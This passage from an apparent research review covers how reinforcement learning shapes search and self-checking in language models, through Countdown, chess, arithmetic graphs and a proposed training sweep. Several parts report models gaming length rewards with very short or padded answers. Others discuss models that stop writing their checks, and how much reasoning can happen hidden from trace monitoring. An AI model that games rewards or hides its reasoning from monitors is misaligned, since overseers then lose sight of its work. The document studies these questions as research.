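The target number is in the prompt, so the network could use attention heads to check a result against it. Lee and colleagues found that 33 of 576 heads gave at least 10 per cent of their attention to the target when the model had written a correct result. Nearly all were in the first 22 of the network's 36 layers.

The researchers found vectors in the later layers that, when active, make words such as "success" or "incorrect" more likely. They ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each one's weights would activate the "success" vectors, then turned off heads in that order until the model stopped recognizing correct solutions. Turning off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough.

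The test used 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and marked as solved. Each time the model was about to judge an attempt, the researchers turned off either all 33 heads or only those three. Either way, the model almost always rejected correct solutions and went on trying others. With the three heads off, most of the "success" vectors became much less active. Turning off the "success" vectors themselves had a weaker effect. The word "this" became less likely but remained, on average, the most likely next word.

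The researchers turned the heads off only while the model was checking an attempt, so they were active again when it wrote the next one. The model could then have caught its mistake when it had rejected a correct solution, but it seldom did. It seems to rely on the verdict in its trace instead of checking old attempts again. The written text is therefore part of the search, because what the model writes about one attempt determines whether it makes another.

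Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole mechanism. Other ways of ranking the heads led to different sets that also disabled checking. Most of these sets had 8 to 17 heads, and one head in layer 17 appears in every set they list. They also studied only cases where the model can check a result against something in the prompt. Checking a historical claim or a step in a proof would require knowledge stored in the network and might use a different mechanism.

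### The same check before training and in a larger model

Some of this mechanism existed before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues gave the base model five examples of solved puzzles in the trained model's format, and it then solved puzzles in the same way. Turning off the attention heads that attend to the target nearly always disrupted the base model's checking too, although it sometimes corrected itself afterwards. Turning off the three heads in layer 17 disrupted the checking less often. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing check and concentrated it in fewer heads.

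The base model clearly had a check, but the evidence that training concentrated it in fewer heads is weaker. The researchers chose the three heads for their effect in the trained model, so we would expect those heads to matter less in any other model. To show that the check became more concentrated, they would have to find the smallest set of heads that performs it in the base model and show that this set has more than three heads.

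The same method worked less cleanly on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had to turn off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, and even then the model usually recovered. It would mark a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." A larger model with more general training may check its work in several ways, so it may have no simple counterpart to a small set of heads found in a Countdown model.

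All of this concerns checking an attempt, but search also requires choosing what to try next. Some of the published traces suggest that the model chose poorly. Given 30, 90, 27 and 19 and a target of 74, the trained model wrote 90 − 30 − 27 + 19 = 52 three times in a row. It correctly rejected the attempt each time but did not use that result to avoid repeating it.

### When the model stops writing its checks

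The model that Lee and colleagues studied always wrote its verdicts, but the Qwen model trained by Gandhi and colleagues stopped doing so during training. Earlier in training, it commented on its attempts in words, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it wrote one attempt after another until it reached the target, without saying that the earlier ones had failed.

The model must still have been checking its results somehow, since it stopped when it found the answer. To decide correctly whether to finish or start another attempt, it had to compare each result with the target. The heads that Lee and colleagues found could do this without a written verdict, but nobody has tested them in a model that leaves the verdict out. If turning them off made such a model continue past a correct solution, that would show that it had been using the same check without writing it down.

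The model still wrote out the candidates, however, so its comments on them were the only part of the search it had stopped writing down. Those comments had done more than reject candidates, since "too high" also suggests trying something smaller. Without the comment, that hint has to come from the numbers themselves or from the network's activations.

### How many steps fit into one forward pass

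If a model can check its attempts silently, it might also be able to generate and reject them silently. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested how many dependent steps a model can learn to do in a single forward pass.

The researchers used graphs in which several branches of equal length spread from a centre. The model receives the links in the graph and the end point of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to follow the whole branch to do better than guessing. Each model trained on branches of one length, and only the answer counted. They used next-token prediction instead of reinforcement learning, which usually leaves a model free to write out its steps.

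A transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, learned to handle branches of three steps, as did Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps. The researchers could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, but it handled seven steps with worked examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off.

The models are limited partly by the difficulty of discovering the method. Models trained on six or more steps never did better than guessing, but the best models trained on shorter branches could handle up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of short and long problems. This fits the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues that training may need some easy problems. When the models could write out the path, they learned to handle 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

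Even the successful models were probably not searching in the sense used here. The small transformer's attention was concentrated on the path from the end point back to the centre. Xu and colleagues call this backtracking, but they mean following a path backwards, not abandoning a failed attempt. Each point on that path leads back to only one other, so the model has no alternatives to try and reject.

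The results therefore suggest a limit on how many steps of reasoning a model is likely to learn to do silently, but they do not rule out internal search on Countdown. A four-number puzzle needs only three operations, and a network could in principle work out many combinations at once. If the limit holds for other tasks, models will have to write down their longer plans, where people can read them. Xu and colleagues see this as support for monitoring reasoning traces as a safety measure.

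### What would count as search inside the network

In the Countdown experiments, the search happens mostly in the written reasoning. The model writes each candidate and its value in the trace, internally compares the value with the target, and then answers or tries again. The model and its text carry out the search together, so they qualify as a mesa-optimizer only if the definition allows the two to count as one system.

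Showing search within a forward pass would take more than a probe that can predict the answer early. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) note that a probe could predict the future output of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the model isn't planning. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that a probe can detect from sites in the network that influence the output.

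Hanna and Ameisen found simple planning of this kind in Qwen3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, and before it wrote the article, it already contained features (patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning) that stood for "accountant". Turning such features off made "an" less likely in cases like this, and amplifying them helped the models in cases they had got wrong. Models of 4 and 8 billion parameters had weaker versions of the same mechanism. On rhyming couplets, though, even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

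Search requires rejecting alternatives, so planning for one word does not yet qualify. A test for search on Countdown would have to find rejected alternatives inside the network. Suppose the numbers are 3, 7 and 25, the target is 46, and the model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Researchers would look for an early layer that represents a failed candidate, such as 3 + 7 + 25 = 35, and then for a comparison between 35 and 46. They would then alter the activations so that 35 appeared to match the target. If the model was searching, later layers should stop computing other combinations and the answer should become 3 + 7 + 25. Without this change, the failure of that sum should affect which combination the later layers compute next. A network that only used rules of thumb to match numbers with expressions would have no failed candidate to alter.

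An expression takes several tokens to write, so the test should also look only at the first token, as Xu and colleagues did by asking for a single point on the graph. In the prefix notation used by Park and colleagues, the first token gives the main operation. Their smallest model had trouble with expressions whose complex part comes last, which suggests that choosing the main operation in one pass would be difficult. The best model to examine would be one trained to answer Countdown puzzles directly, as in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, because reinforcement learning could not then reward it for writing out a search.

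## Experiments that control the pretraining data as well

An experimenter who downloaded a Countdown model usually cannot tell when it learned to search, whether it searches in its text or inside the network. A habit that seems to appear during reinforcement learning may come from worked examples in the developer's unpublished pretraining data.

Some researchers therefore pretrain their own models on text they have chosen. These models are small, with at most about a billion parameters, and have little knowledge outside their subject. But the researchers can check whether the training data contained examples of a behaviour, and can repeat the experiment after changing that part of the data.

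### Models that settle on one answer format

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The pretraining text usually combined mathematical documents with up to three sets of questions and answers, each in a style that a program can recognize.

| Dataset | Questions | Style of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | Python code in a function that always has the same name |
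| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary language |

They then rewarded the models for correct answers to GSM8K's training questions. To mark an answer written in code, they ran the code.

The 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets mixed their styles at first. With PPO, it switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code within its first pass through the training questions, and its accuracy rose fastest in that period. By the end of training, its pass@64 had fallen slightly, so it had become more reliable but less varied. When Zhao and colleagues made the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times as strong, the model kept some answers in ordinary language. It reached a similar accuracy on single attempts, and its pass@64 stayed level.

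The style that takes over is usually the one that gave the most accurate answers before reinforcement learning, even if it was not the most common. When one small model was pretrained on TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, 62 per cent of its answers were at first in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28 per cent in the TinyGSM style, but it soon wrote mostly in the TinyGSM style. With eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the model started with a similar mixture and was again more accurate in the TinyGSM style, but it settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 style and its accuracy dropped. Neither the frequency of a style nor its accuracy at the start was enough to predict the outcome. Counting how often a Countdown model backtracks before reinforcement learning may also not be enough to predict what the reward will strengthen.

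Model size also affected which style came to dominate. After pretraining on all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model ended up using ordinary language, although this was its rarest style at the start and TinyGSM-style code was more accurate. On the mixture with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1, the larger model ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 style, while the smaller one used TinyGSM's. The larger model finished with higher accuracy in both cases. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it was better able to answer in ordinary language, while the smaller one had to rely on simple, predictable code.

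GRPO also drove the models towards one style, but training was less stable and accuracy often collapsed briefly before recovering. In expert iteration, Zhao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, fine-tuned the original model on the correct ones, and used the fine-tuned model to produce the next set of answers. After three rounds, the models showed only a mild preference for one style, which they attribute to starting again from the original model in every round. A model pretrained on eight copies of TinyGSM scored below 45 per cent on GSM8K after expert iteration, compared with 60 per cent after PPO.

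Reinforcement learning also raised scores on MATH-500. Three 1-billion-parameter models whose pretraining included OpenMathInstruct2 rose from between 33 and 35 per cent to about 44. The model with TinyGSM alone rose from 4.8 to 9.6 per cent, and the one with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 rose from 8.6 to 12.6. Pretraining data therefore made a difference of up to 30 points before reinforcement learning, which added 10 at most. Zhao and colleagues say that models pretrained on either OpenMathInstruct set improved the most, because those sets contain problems resembling MATH. Their figures support this only for OpenMathInstruct2, since the model with OpenMathInstruct1 gained slightly less than the one with TinyGSM alone.

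None of these styles involves search, but reward could select among search habits in the same way. If written-out searches were rare in the pretraining data but succeeded more often than other answers, reward could make them nearly universal within one pass through the puzzles.

### Arithmetic problems built from graphs

Zhao and colleagues knew which datasets their models had been trained on, but not exactly which reasoning steps each problem required. Zhang and colleagues controlled the steps as well. They trained 100-million-parameter models with the Qwen2.5 architecture from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems.

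A program generates a dependency graph, in which each quantity is either given or calculated from others by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. It then turns the graph into a story about zoo animals, schools or a film festival. In one school problem, Westhaven City has 3 public high schools, the same number of elementary schools and 2 medical schools, for a total of 8. The number of medical schools in another city depends on that total, and the chain continues until the model can work out how many high schools Evervale City has. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and the same graph can appear in any of the three stories.

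Because the program has the graph, it can also check the reasoning. A parser extracts each step from the model's solution and compares it with the graph. An answer counts as correct only if the final result is right and every required step uses the right quantities and gets the right value. Extra steps don't count against it. Checking the steps removes most of the lucky guesses that complicate pass@k on competition problems.

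### The edge of competence

In the main experiment, the pretraining problems had 2 to 10 operations. After pretraining, the model could solve nearly all problems of that size within 128 attempts. It solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then trained copies of this model with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems with a different range of operation counts.

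| Operations in the training problems | Relation to pretraining | Reward during training |
|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | Already covered | Levels off |
| 9–12 | Partly covered | Rises clearly |
| 11–14 | Just beyond | Rises clearly |
| 17–20 | Far beyond | Levels off |

(The paper's list of training data gives the easiest range as 8–10.)

On test problems with 2 to 10 operations, single-attempt accuracy rose, but pass@128 did not improve with any of the four training sets. On larger problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations always raised pass@128, even on those with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything the model had trained on. The largest gain was 42 per cent.

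The paper does not specify whether the 42 per cent figure means percentage points or a relative increase. Percentage points are more likely, because the appendix describes similar gains as points, and a 42 per cent relative increase on a score near zero would be very small. The same uncertainty applies to two other headline figures, a 60 per cent gain from exposure to a new story and a 10.8 per cent gain from mid-training.

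Zhang and colleagues call the useful range the model's edge of competence, meaning problems that the model usually fails on one attempt but can solve within many. This range suits GRPO, which gives no training signal when a group of answers is all wrong or all right. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models saved partway through pretraining and reports a shortage of correct answers from the earliest ones.

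The edge moves as the model improves, so Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting the model periodically and choosing new problems. Their result agrees with Ran-Milo and colleagues' finding that training on the hardest problems alone works poorly.

The edge also depends on what pretraining covered. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning problems at 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of the hardest pretraining problems, those with up to 10 operations. A larger share always gave a better final model, but reinforcement learning contributed most when the share was moderate. At a share of 20 per cent, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. It contributed less when pretraining consisted mostly of easy problems, because the model had learned too little beforehand, or when hard problems were plentiful, because the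 model had less room to improve.

### How this bears on the pass@k dispute

Zhang and colleagues obtained the opposing pass@k results of Yue and colleagues and of Yuan and colleagues using one base model and one algorithm. Pass@128 did not change on problems that pretraining had covered, but it rose on problems just beyond that coverage. They conclude that the earlier studies disagree because they tested problems of different difficulty.

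This explanation fits the results, but nobody can confirm it for the models that Yue and colleagues tested, because those models' pretraining data are unknown. A related Qwen model can complete MATH-500 questions from memory, which makes it plausible that pretraining had covered standard benchmarks well.

Some of the gains are also weaker evidence of a new ability than others. By definition, the base model can already solve some problems at the edge of its competence, so reward may only have made those solutions more common. The improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is more convincing, because the base model hardly ever solved them and they were not used in reinforcement learning. Even there, 128 attempts are too few to distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in several thousand.

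Qu describes the same pattern as three regimes. A model that already produces complete solutions needs only amplification. One that has the separate skills but rarely combines them is limited by composition, and one that lacks some of the skills is limited by acquisition. The problems with 2 to 10 operations fall in the amplification regime, and those with 15 to 20 in the composition regime. Earlier training may also matter. Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models also improved results when the models were given many attempts, whereas fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

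### How much exposure a model needs

Zhang and colleagues also tested what happens when a skill is almost absent from pretraining. The pretraining data had zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, but its school problems had only two operations and made up 0, 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the data. In reinforcement learning, half the problems were about the zoo and half about schools, and both kinds had up to 20 operations.

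The model failed to learn to solve school problems when they made up none or only 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. At 1 per cent it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and the gain in pass@128 reached 60 per cent. The threshold in this experiment therefore lay between 0.1 and 1 per cent, or roughly 10 million to 100 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion. The experiment covered only one model size and one very simple kind of example.

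The threshold also depends on what the examples contain. When school problems made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data but covered the full range of difficulty, reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone considerably improved the model on school problems. There seems to be a second threshold in the reinforcement learning data. When the simplest school problems made up 1 per cent of the pretraining data, the model made little progress on school problems if these were at most 1 per cent of the rewarded problems. At 10 per cent, its pass@128 on school problems rose by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

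A related experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues shows that quantity is not all that matters. Their models were pretrained on long chains of random single steps that lengthened or shortened a string of symbols, and then learned to merge steps through reward. The researchers varied how likely a shortening step was when one was possible. Raising this likelihood produced more shortening steps overall, but also longer unbroken runs of them.

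To separate the two effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a control model on data with the same total share of shortening steps but shorter runs. During reinforcement learning, this model failed to develop merged steps as the original had, and behaved like a model that had seen fewer shortening steps altogether, so it needed to see the steps in sequence. They did not test whether search works the same way. If it does, a corpus would have to show failed attempts followed by new ones in the same document, and frequent examples of each in separate documents would not be enough.

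### Dividing a budget between mid-training and reward

Mid-training offers another way to supply missing skills, and Zhang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning at equal cost. Training on one token takes about 6 calculations per parameter. In reinforcement learning, each token takes about 2 to generate, 2 to compare with the starting model and 6 for the update, or 10 in total. Training on N problems, with r answers of L tokens to each, therefore costs as much as mid-training on

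T = (5/3) × N × r × L tokens

One hundred steps of reinforcement learning, with 1,024 problems per step, six answers per problem and 2,048 tokens per answer, use about as much compute as 2.1 billion tokens of mid-training. The main text lists only 1 billion tokens for the run without reinforcement learning, which would not be an equal budget, but the appendix lists matched budgets from about 1 to 20 billion tokens.

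The researchers spent 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the budget on reinforcement learning and the rest on mid-training. Four-fifths of the mid-training problems had 11 to 14 operations, and the rest repeated the pretraining range to prevent forgetting. A 20 per cent share for reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on a single attempt at test problems with 11 to 14 operations, while an 80 per cent share was best for problems with 15 to 20. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on these hardest problems.

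However, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems when the budget was 8.4 billion tokens or more. Even with equal budgets, the two methods give the model different information. In mid-training it reads worked solutions to problems with 11 to 14 operations, whereas in reinforcement learning it has to find solutions itself. The results are therefore useful for deciding how to use a training budget, but they don't show that mid-training makes a model better at discovering solutions. The comparison also suggests that Llama's improvement on Countdown after training on text rich in backtracking is part of a wider pattern, in which a little preparatory training makes the reward more effective.

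### Rewarding correct steps

With an ordinary outcome reward, a model can earn full marks for a right answer reached through wrong steps, as Mini-R1 did on Countdown. Zhang and colleagues could measure this directly and tried a reward that takes the steps into account:

R = α × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (share of steps that are right)

The best balance they found was an α of 0.2. With this setting, a solution with nine of its ten steps correct but a wrong answer earns 0.72, while a right answer with only half its steps correct earns 0.6. The reward can therefore favour mostly correct reasoning over a lucky right answer, and it gives the model something to learn from even when no answer in a group is right.

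They also tried a stricter version that rewards a right answer only if every step is correct. This sets a clearer standard but brings back the problem of groups with no reward. Including the steps in the reward raised accuracy on single attempts by 4 to 5 per cent on problems with 15 to 20 operations, and reduced errors in the structure of the solutions. Since the test also requires every step to be right, part of the gain may come from training the model on the standard used to grade it.

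This kind of reward would be harder to design for Countdown. A checker can verify the arithmetic in an attempt, but a correct calculation may not lead to the target, and a failed attempt may still have been sensible. Rewarding steps that lie on one known solution would teach the model to follow that solution and could discourage it from exploring others.

Each arithmetic problem has a fixed derivation, so the model has to work out which quantities it needs and in what order, but it never has to guess, test the guess and try something else. The experiments therefore show when reward can extend a chain of known steps. Testing whether the same conditions apply to search would require a task with real alternatives.

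### Chess as a search task with known pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess for this purpose. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games people played on the website Lichess. The pretraining data contained only sequences of moves, with no explanations or discarded alternatives.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play. For each puzzle, a pretrained model generated several possible continuations of the game. The researchers merged the continuations that began with the same moves into a tree, wrote the tree out branch by branch and added the correct solution at the end. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move the model played in the puzzle was correct.

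The results resemble the pass@k findings from mathematics. Single-attempt accuracy rose in every run, but pass@16 hardly changed for the larger models and sometimes fell slightly. For the 20-million-parameter model, pass@16 rose sharply at first and then more slowly. Models with better pretraining also performed better after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same relationship when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematical text.

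A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, which made it possible to track how the model's preferences changed. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that was already the model's first choice. This helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat, since gains on some puzzles can offset losses on others.

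Shen and colleagues describe the moves with a probability below 5 per cent as nearly absent before reinforcement learning. That threshold is generous, because a move with a probability of 4 per cent would appear at least once in 16 attempts about half the time. Many of these cases would therefore count as sharpening in a pass@k test.

The written trees give more direct evidence about search. In a comparison of models with 20 and 50 million parameters, reinforcement learning made the trees wider but not deeper. The models proposed better moves for both sides, included the correct move more often, and became more likely to choose the best candidate they generated. They still had trouble with solutions longer than five moves.

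This is closer to search than anything in the arithmetic experiments, but the models learned to write trees from examples rather than from reward. The traces also list moves without evaluating them, so any evaluation of a line has to happen inside the network. The definition of search requires the failure of one line to influence which line the model tries next, and the wider trees do not show whether that happened.

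Two other studies from 2026 pretrain small models on mazes before reinforcement learning. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a model that has learned to follow a given correct path through each maze. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pretrains a 3-million-parameter model on 1.3 million mazes, with up to 16 paths of different lengths for each. All those paths reach the goal, so the model is never trained on a dead end. Both studies were designed to compare training objectives. A maze experiment on the origin of backtracking would vary how many failed paths the pretraining data contain.

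### Controlling one skill in a pretrained model

Pretraining a model from scratch for every condition takes a lot of compute, and Abdulsalam and colleagues tried a form of control that takes less, using Qwen3-4B. They had the model simplify logic circuits but replaced the names of the gates with meaningless symbols. A short fine-tuning taught the model to remove one gate at a time. To solve the harder circuits within the length limit, the model had to remove several gates in one step, which the fine-tuning examples did not show.

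Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved these harder circuits even with 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty. Every solution used at least one valid shortcut. The model also applied a shortcut that neither the examples nor the training problems had required, and did so correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

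The disguised symbols make it less likely that the model was repeating solutions from its pretraining data. Pretraining could still have helped, because Qwen3's data probably included a good deal about logic, which the model could apply once it had worked out what a symbol meant. As with the strings of symbols, the task did not require the model to abandon a failed attempt.

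## Designing a mid-size sweep, and how far its results would carry to frontier models

Most experiments that control the pretraining data use tasks in which a model never has to abandon an attempt. Countdown does require this, but most Countdown experiments start from models whose training data is unpublished. A sweep, a set of training runs that vary chosen conditions and hold the rest fixed, could combine controlled pretraining data with a task like Countdown. Such a bridge experiment would keep much of a toy study's control while using the training stages of frontier models.

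### Open models with known training data

Experimenters can avoid pretraining their own models by starting from a family with published training data and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 offers both, and its RL-Zero models are existing examples of base models trained directly with reinforcement learning.

An experimenter could train Olmo 3 on Countdown twice, once from the end of pretraining and once from the end of mid-training. Mid-training includes many reasoning traces, so if backtracking emerged only in the second run, it would probably have come from mid-training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* made a similar comparison with OLMo-2-7B, though with random rewards.

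This comparison could not show which part of the mid-training data mattered, because the model also learned mathematics and code from the same 100 billion tokens. To find out, researchers would have to repeat mid-training from the same starting point, with and without the traces that contain failed attempts.

Olmo 3 also comes in only two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. To follow an effect across several smaller sizes, researchers would have to pretrain their own models.

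### From toy conditions to frontier conditions

The table pairs conditions from toy studies with settings for small language models. The pairings are judgements assembled from separate studies, not established equivalences.

| Condition | Toy study | Small language model | Frontier counterpart | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search depth and branching | Levels in a tree, children per node | Numbers in a Countdown puzzle, permitted operations | Steps in a long task, options at each step | Different candidates tried before success, compared with random order |
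| Task diversity | One kind of maze or several | 1 to 256 kinds of puzzle | Many training environments | Accuracy on kinds of puzzle absent from training |
| Backtracking text in pretraining | None, or a chosen amount | 0, 0.1 or 1 per cent of tokens | Reasoning traces in mid-training data | How often a failed check leads to a new candidate |
| Token budget and length penalty | Step limit, or a cost per step | 512 or 2,048 tokens | Tens of thousands of tokens | Accuracy at each budget, share of answers cut off |
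| Reward density | Reward only at the goal | Correct answers only, or partial credit | Partial credit on long tasks | Share of groups in which the answers earn different rewards |
| Model size | Up to about 20 million parameters | 0.5 to 3 billion | Hundreds of billions or more | Change in each effect as size grows |
| Amount of reinforcement learning | Thousands of updates on one task | About 256,000 sampled answers | Millions of sampled answers | Accuracy and search measures after equal numbers of answers |

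Depth and branching are hard to separate in Countdown, because adding a number increases both. Three numbers give 18 possible first steps, since there are three pairs and six ways to combine each (one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients). Four numbers give 36 and five give 60. If the rules allow only addition and subtraction, a four-number puzzle also has 18 possible first steps, but its solution takes three operations instead of two. Comparing it with the ordinary three-number puzzle would help show the effect of depth, although the later steps would still differ.

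### More kinds of puzzle

Hubinger and colleagues argued that training on many different tasks should favour a network that searches when it runs. The nearest test with language models is *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026), which introduced 400 puzzle environments. Each has one program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty and another that checks the answers.

Zeng and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments. They tested each model on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that were not in any of the collections. Accuracy on these problems rose with the number of training environments for all four models. Because a single environment can generate unlimited problems, they conclude that variety helped in a way that more problems from the same environments would not.

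The result fits the argument about diversity, but the test measured only accuracy, so it could not show whether the models searched more. A model trained on 256 kinds of puzzle may just have learned 256 sets of useful rules, some of which also apply elsewhere. Each collection of environments contained all the smaller ones, so the experiment tested only one way of growing from 1 environment to 256. A different choice of the first four or sixteen environments might have given a different curve.

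*RLVE* adjusts difficulty to the model. Training starts with the easiest problems, and when the model correctly answers 90 per cent of the problems at the hardest current level, the program adds the next level. Training at a fixed low difficulty stalled once the model had mastered those problems, and training on a wide fixed range wasted most of the problems. Adaptive difficulty therefore works well for training, but it would confound a sweep meant to control search depth, because stronger models would move on to deeper puzzles than weaker ones.

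### Token budgets on Countdown

A model can try only as many candidates as fit in its token budget. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) measured the effect of this limit on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Each puzzle supplies four numbers from 1 to 50, and the target is always 24.

| Token budget | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 61.3% |

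The figure for 4,096 tokens comes from the model trained with 2,048, so the model could use a larger budget than it had in training. A model fine-tuned on solutions alone scored 40.7 per cent whatever the budget.

These results come from the team's own method, in which the reward depends on a critic that compares the model's answer with an expert's. With an ordinary checker and a budget of 2,048 tokens, the same starting model reached 57.7 per cent. The curve may have a different shape when the reward comes from the checker.

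A published trace shows the model using its budget inefficiently. It makes 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6 on the twentieth attempt, with 48 ÷ (19 − (11 + 6)). Four of the earlier attempts repeat a previous combination exactly, apart from brackets, and a fifth only rearranges one. The model first calculates 48 × 11 ÷ (19 − 6) as 40.615 and labels it too high. Six attempts later it calculates the same quantity in another order, gets 41.459 because of a division error, and labels that too low. A longer budget therefore adds fewer new candidates than the number of attempts suggests.

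Developers can also make length part of the reward. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes a Countdown experiment with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, in which each prompt stated a token budget. One version of the reward gave a bonus to any answer shorter than the budget, and the model learned to write very short answers because they were the safest way to get the bonus. Another version gave the bonus only if the answer's length was close enough to the budget, with the allowed difference narrowing from 600 to 100 tokens during training. With this reward, the model followed the budget and did better when told to think for longer, but it remained less accurate than a model rewarded only for format and correctness.

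A length target can also encourage padding. In one example, the model finds the answer, recalculates it several times and remarks that it is still within about 300 tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a reasoning model trained on a decentralized network of computers, uses a gradual penalty instead:

reward = task reward − α × |target length − actual length|

The target is one of a few fixed values, such as 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Any reward of this kind gives the model a goal besides solving the puzzle, so a plain upper limit is better for a study of search.

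### A worked design

The sweep below combines elements of these studies with the controlled pretraining of Zhang and colleagues. The full design does not appear in any of the studies.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters |
| Written-out searches in pretraining | 0, 0.1 and 1 per cent of tokens |
| Largest puzzles in training | 3, 4 and 5 numbers |
| Token budget | 512 and 2,048 |
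| Random seeds | 5 |

Three sizes and three pretraining mixtures require nine base models. Each goes through reinforcement learning under six combinations of puzzle size and token budget, with five seeds per combination, for a total of 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 270 runs.

All nine models would train on 100 billion tokens. The written-out searches would come from puzzles other than Countdown, so that a model could learn to try again without learning a method for the test. Each search would include failed attempts followed by new ones, because Abdulsalam and colleagues found that models needed training data that showed the steps of their task in sequence. Mixtures with fewer searches would include more solutions to the same puzzles without failed attempts, so that models trained on more searches would not also be trained on more mathematics.

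The shares of 0.1 and 1 per cent lie on either side of the threshold that Zhang and colleagues found in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But in a corpus ten times as large, 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens, which was enough in their experiment. If a model learns from 0.1 per cent of the larger corpus, the absolute quantity may matter more than the share. Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's behaviour with only 8.3 million tokens, but supplied them just before reinforcement learning.

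A five-number puzzle has 5! × 4⁴ × 14 = 430,080 possible expressions, and an untrained model may never solve one. Work by Ran-Milo and colleagues suggests that models learn little from reward without easier problems, so the training sets with larger puzzles would keep an equal share of each smaller size. The tests would give every model puzzles with three to six numbers.

A consistent ranking is much harder to explain by chance with five seeds than with three. If three conditions made no difference, the chance that one named in advance would come last on every seed would be 1 in 27 with three seeds and 1 in 243 with five. But these seeds repeat only the reinforcement learning. Each combination of size and pretraining mixture has a single base model, so chance variation in its pretraining would affect all 30 runs that start from it. Training a few extra base models at the smallest size would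 show how large this effect can be.

### What the runs would cost

At the $30 per run claimed for TinyZero, 270 runs would cost about $8,100, excluding pretraining. That is the low end of a wide range, because computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and a larger model may also need more processors to hold it in memory. Cai and colleagues used 16 H100 GPUs for their 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models and 32 for their 7-billion-parameter model. Longer traces also raise the cost, which grows faster than trace length.

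Each Countdown step in Cai and colleagues' work took 270 seconds, or 1.2 GPU-hours, with the ordinary checker. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, $30 would pay for only 12 such steps.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) paid $120 to $140 to train a 0.8-billion-parameter model for one full pass through its data. At that price, 270 one-pass runs would cost $32,400 to $37,800. Their model used a retrieval tool and could write up to 8,192 tokens, so its runs were longer than most Countdown runs.

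The nine models have 15 billion parameters in total. Pretraining each model on 100 billion tokens, at 6 calculations per parameter per token, would take 9 × 10²¹ calculations altogether. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, that is 6,250 GPU-hours, or $12,500 at the same rental price. Pretraining each of the smallest models would cost about $420, so repeating those runs is affordable.

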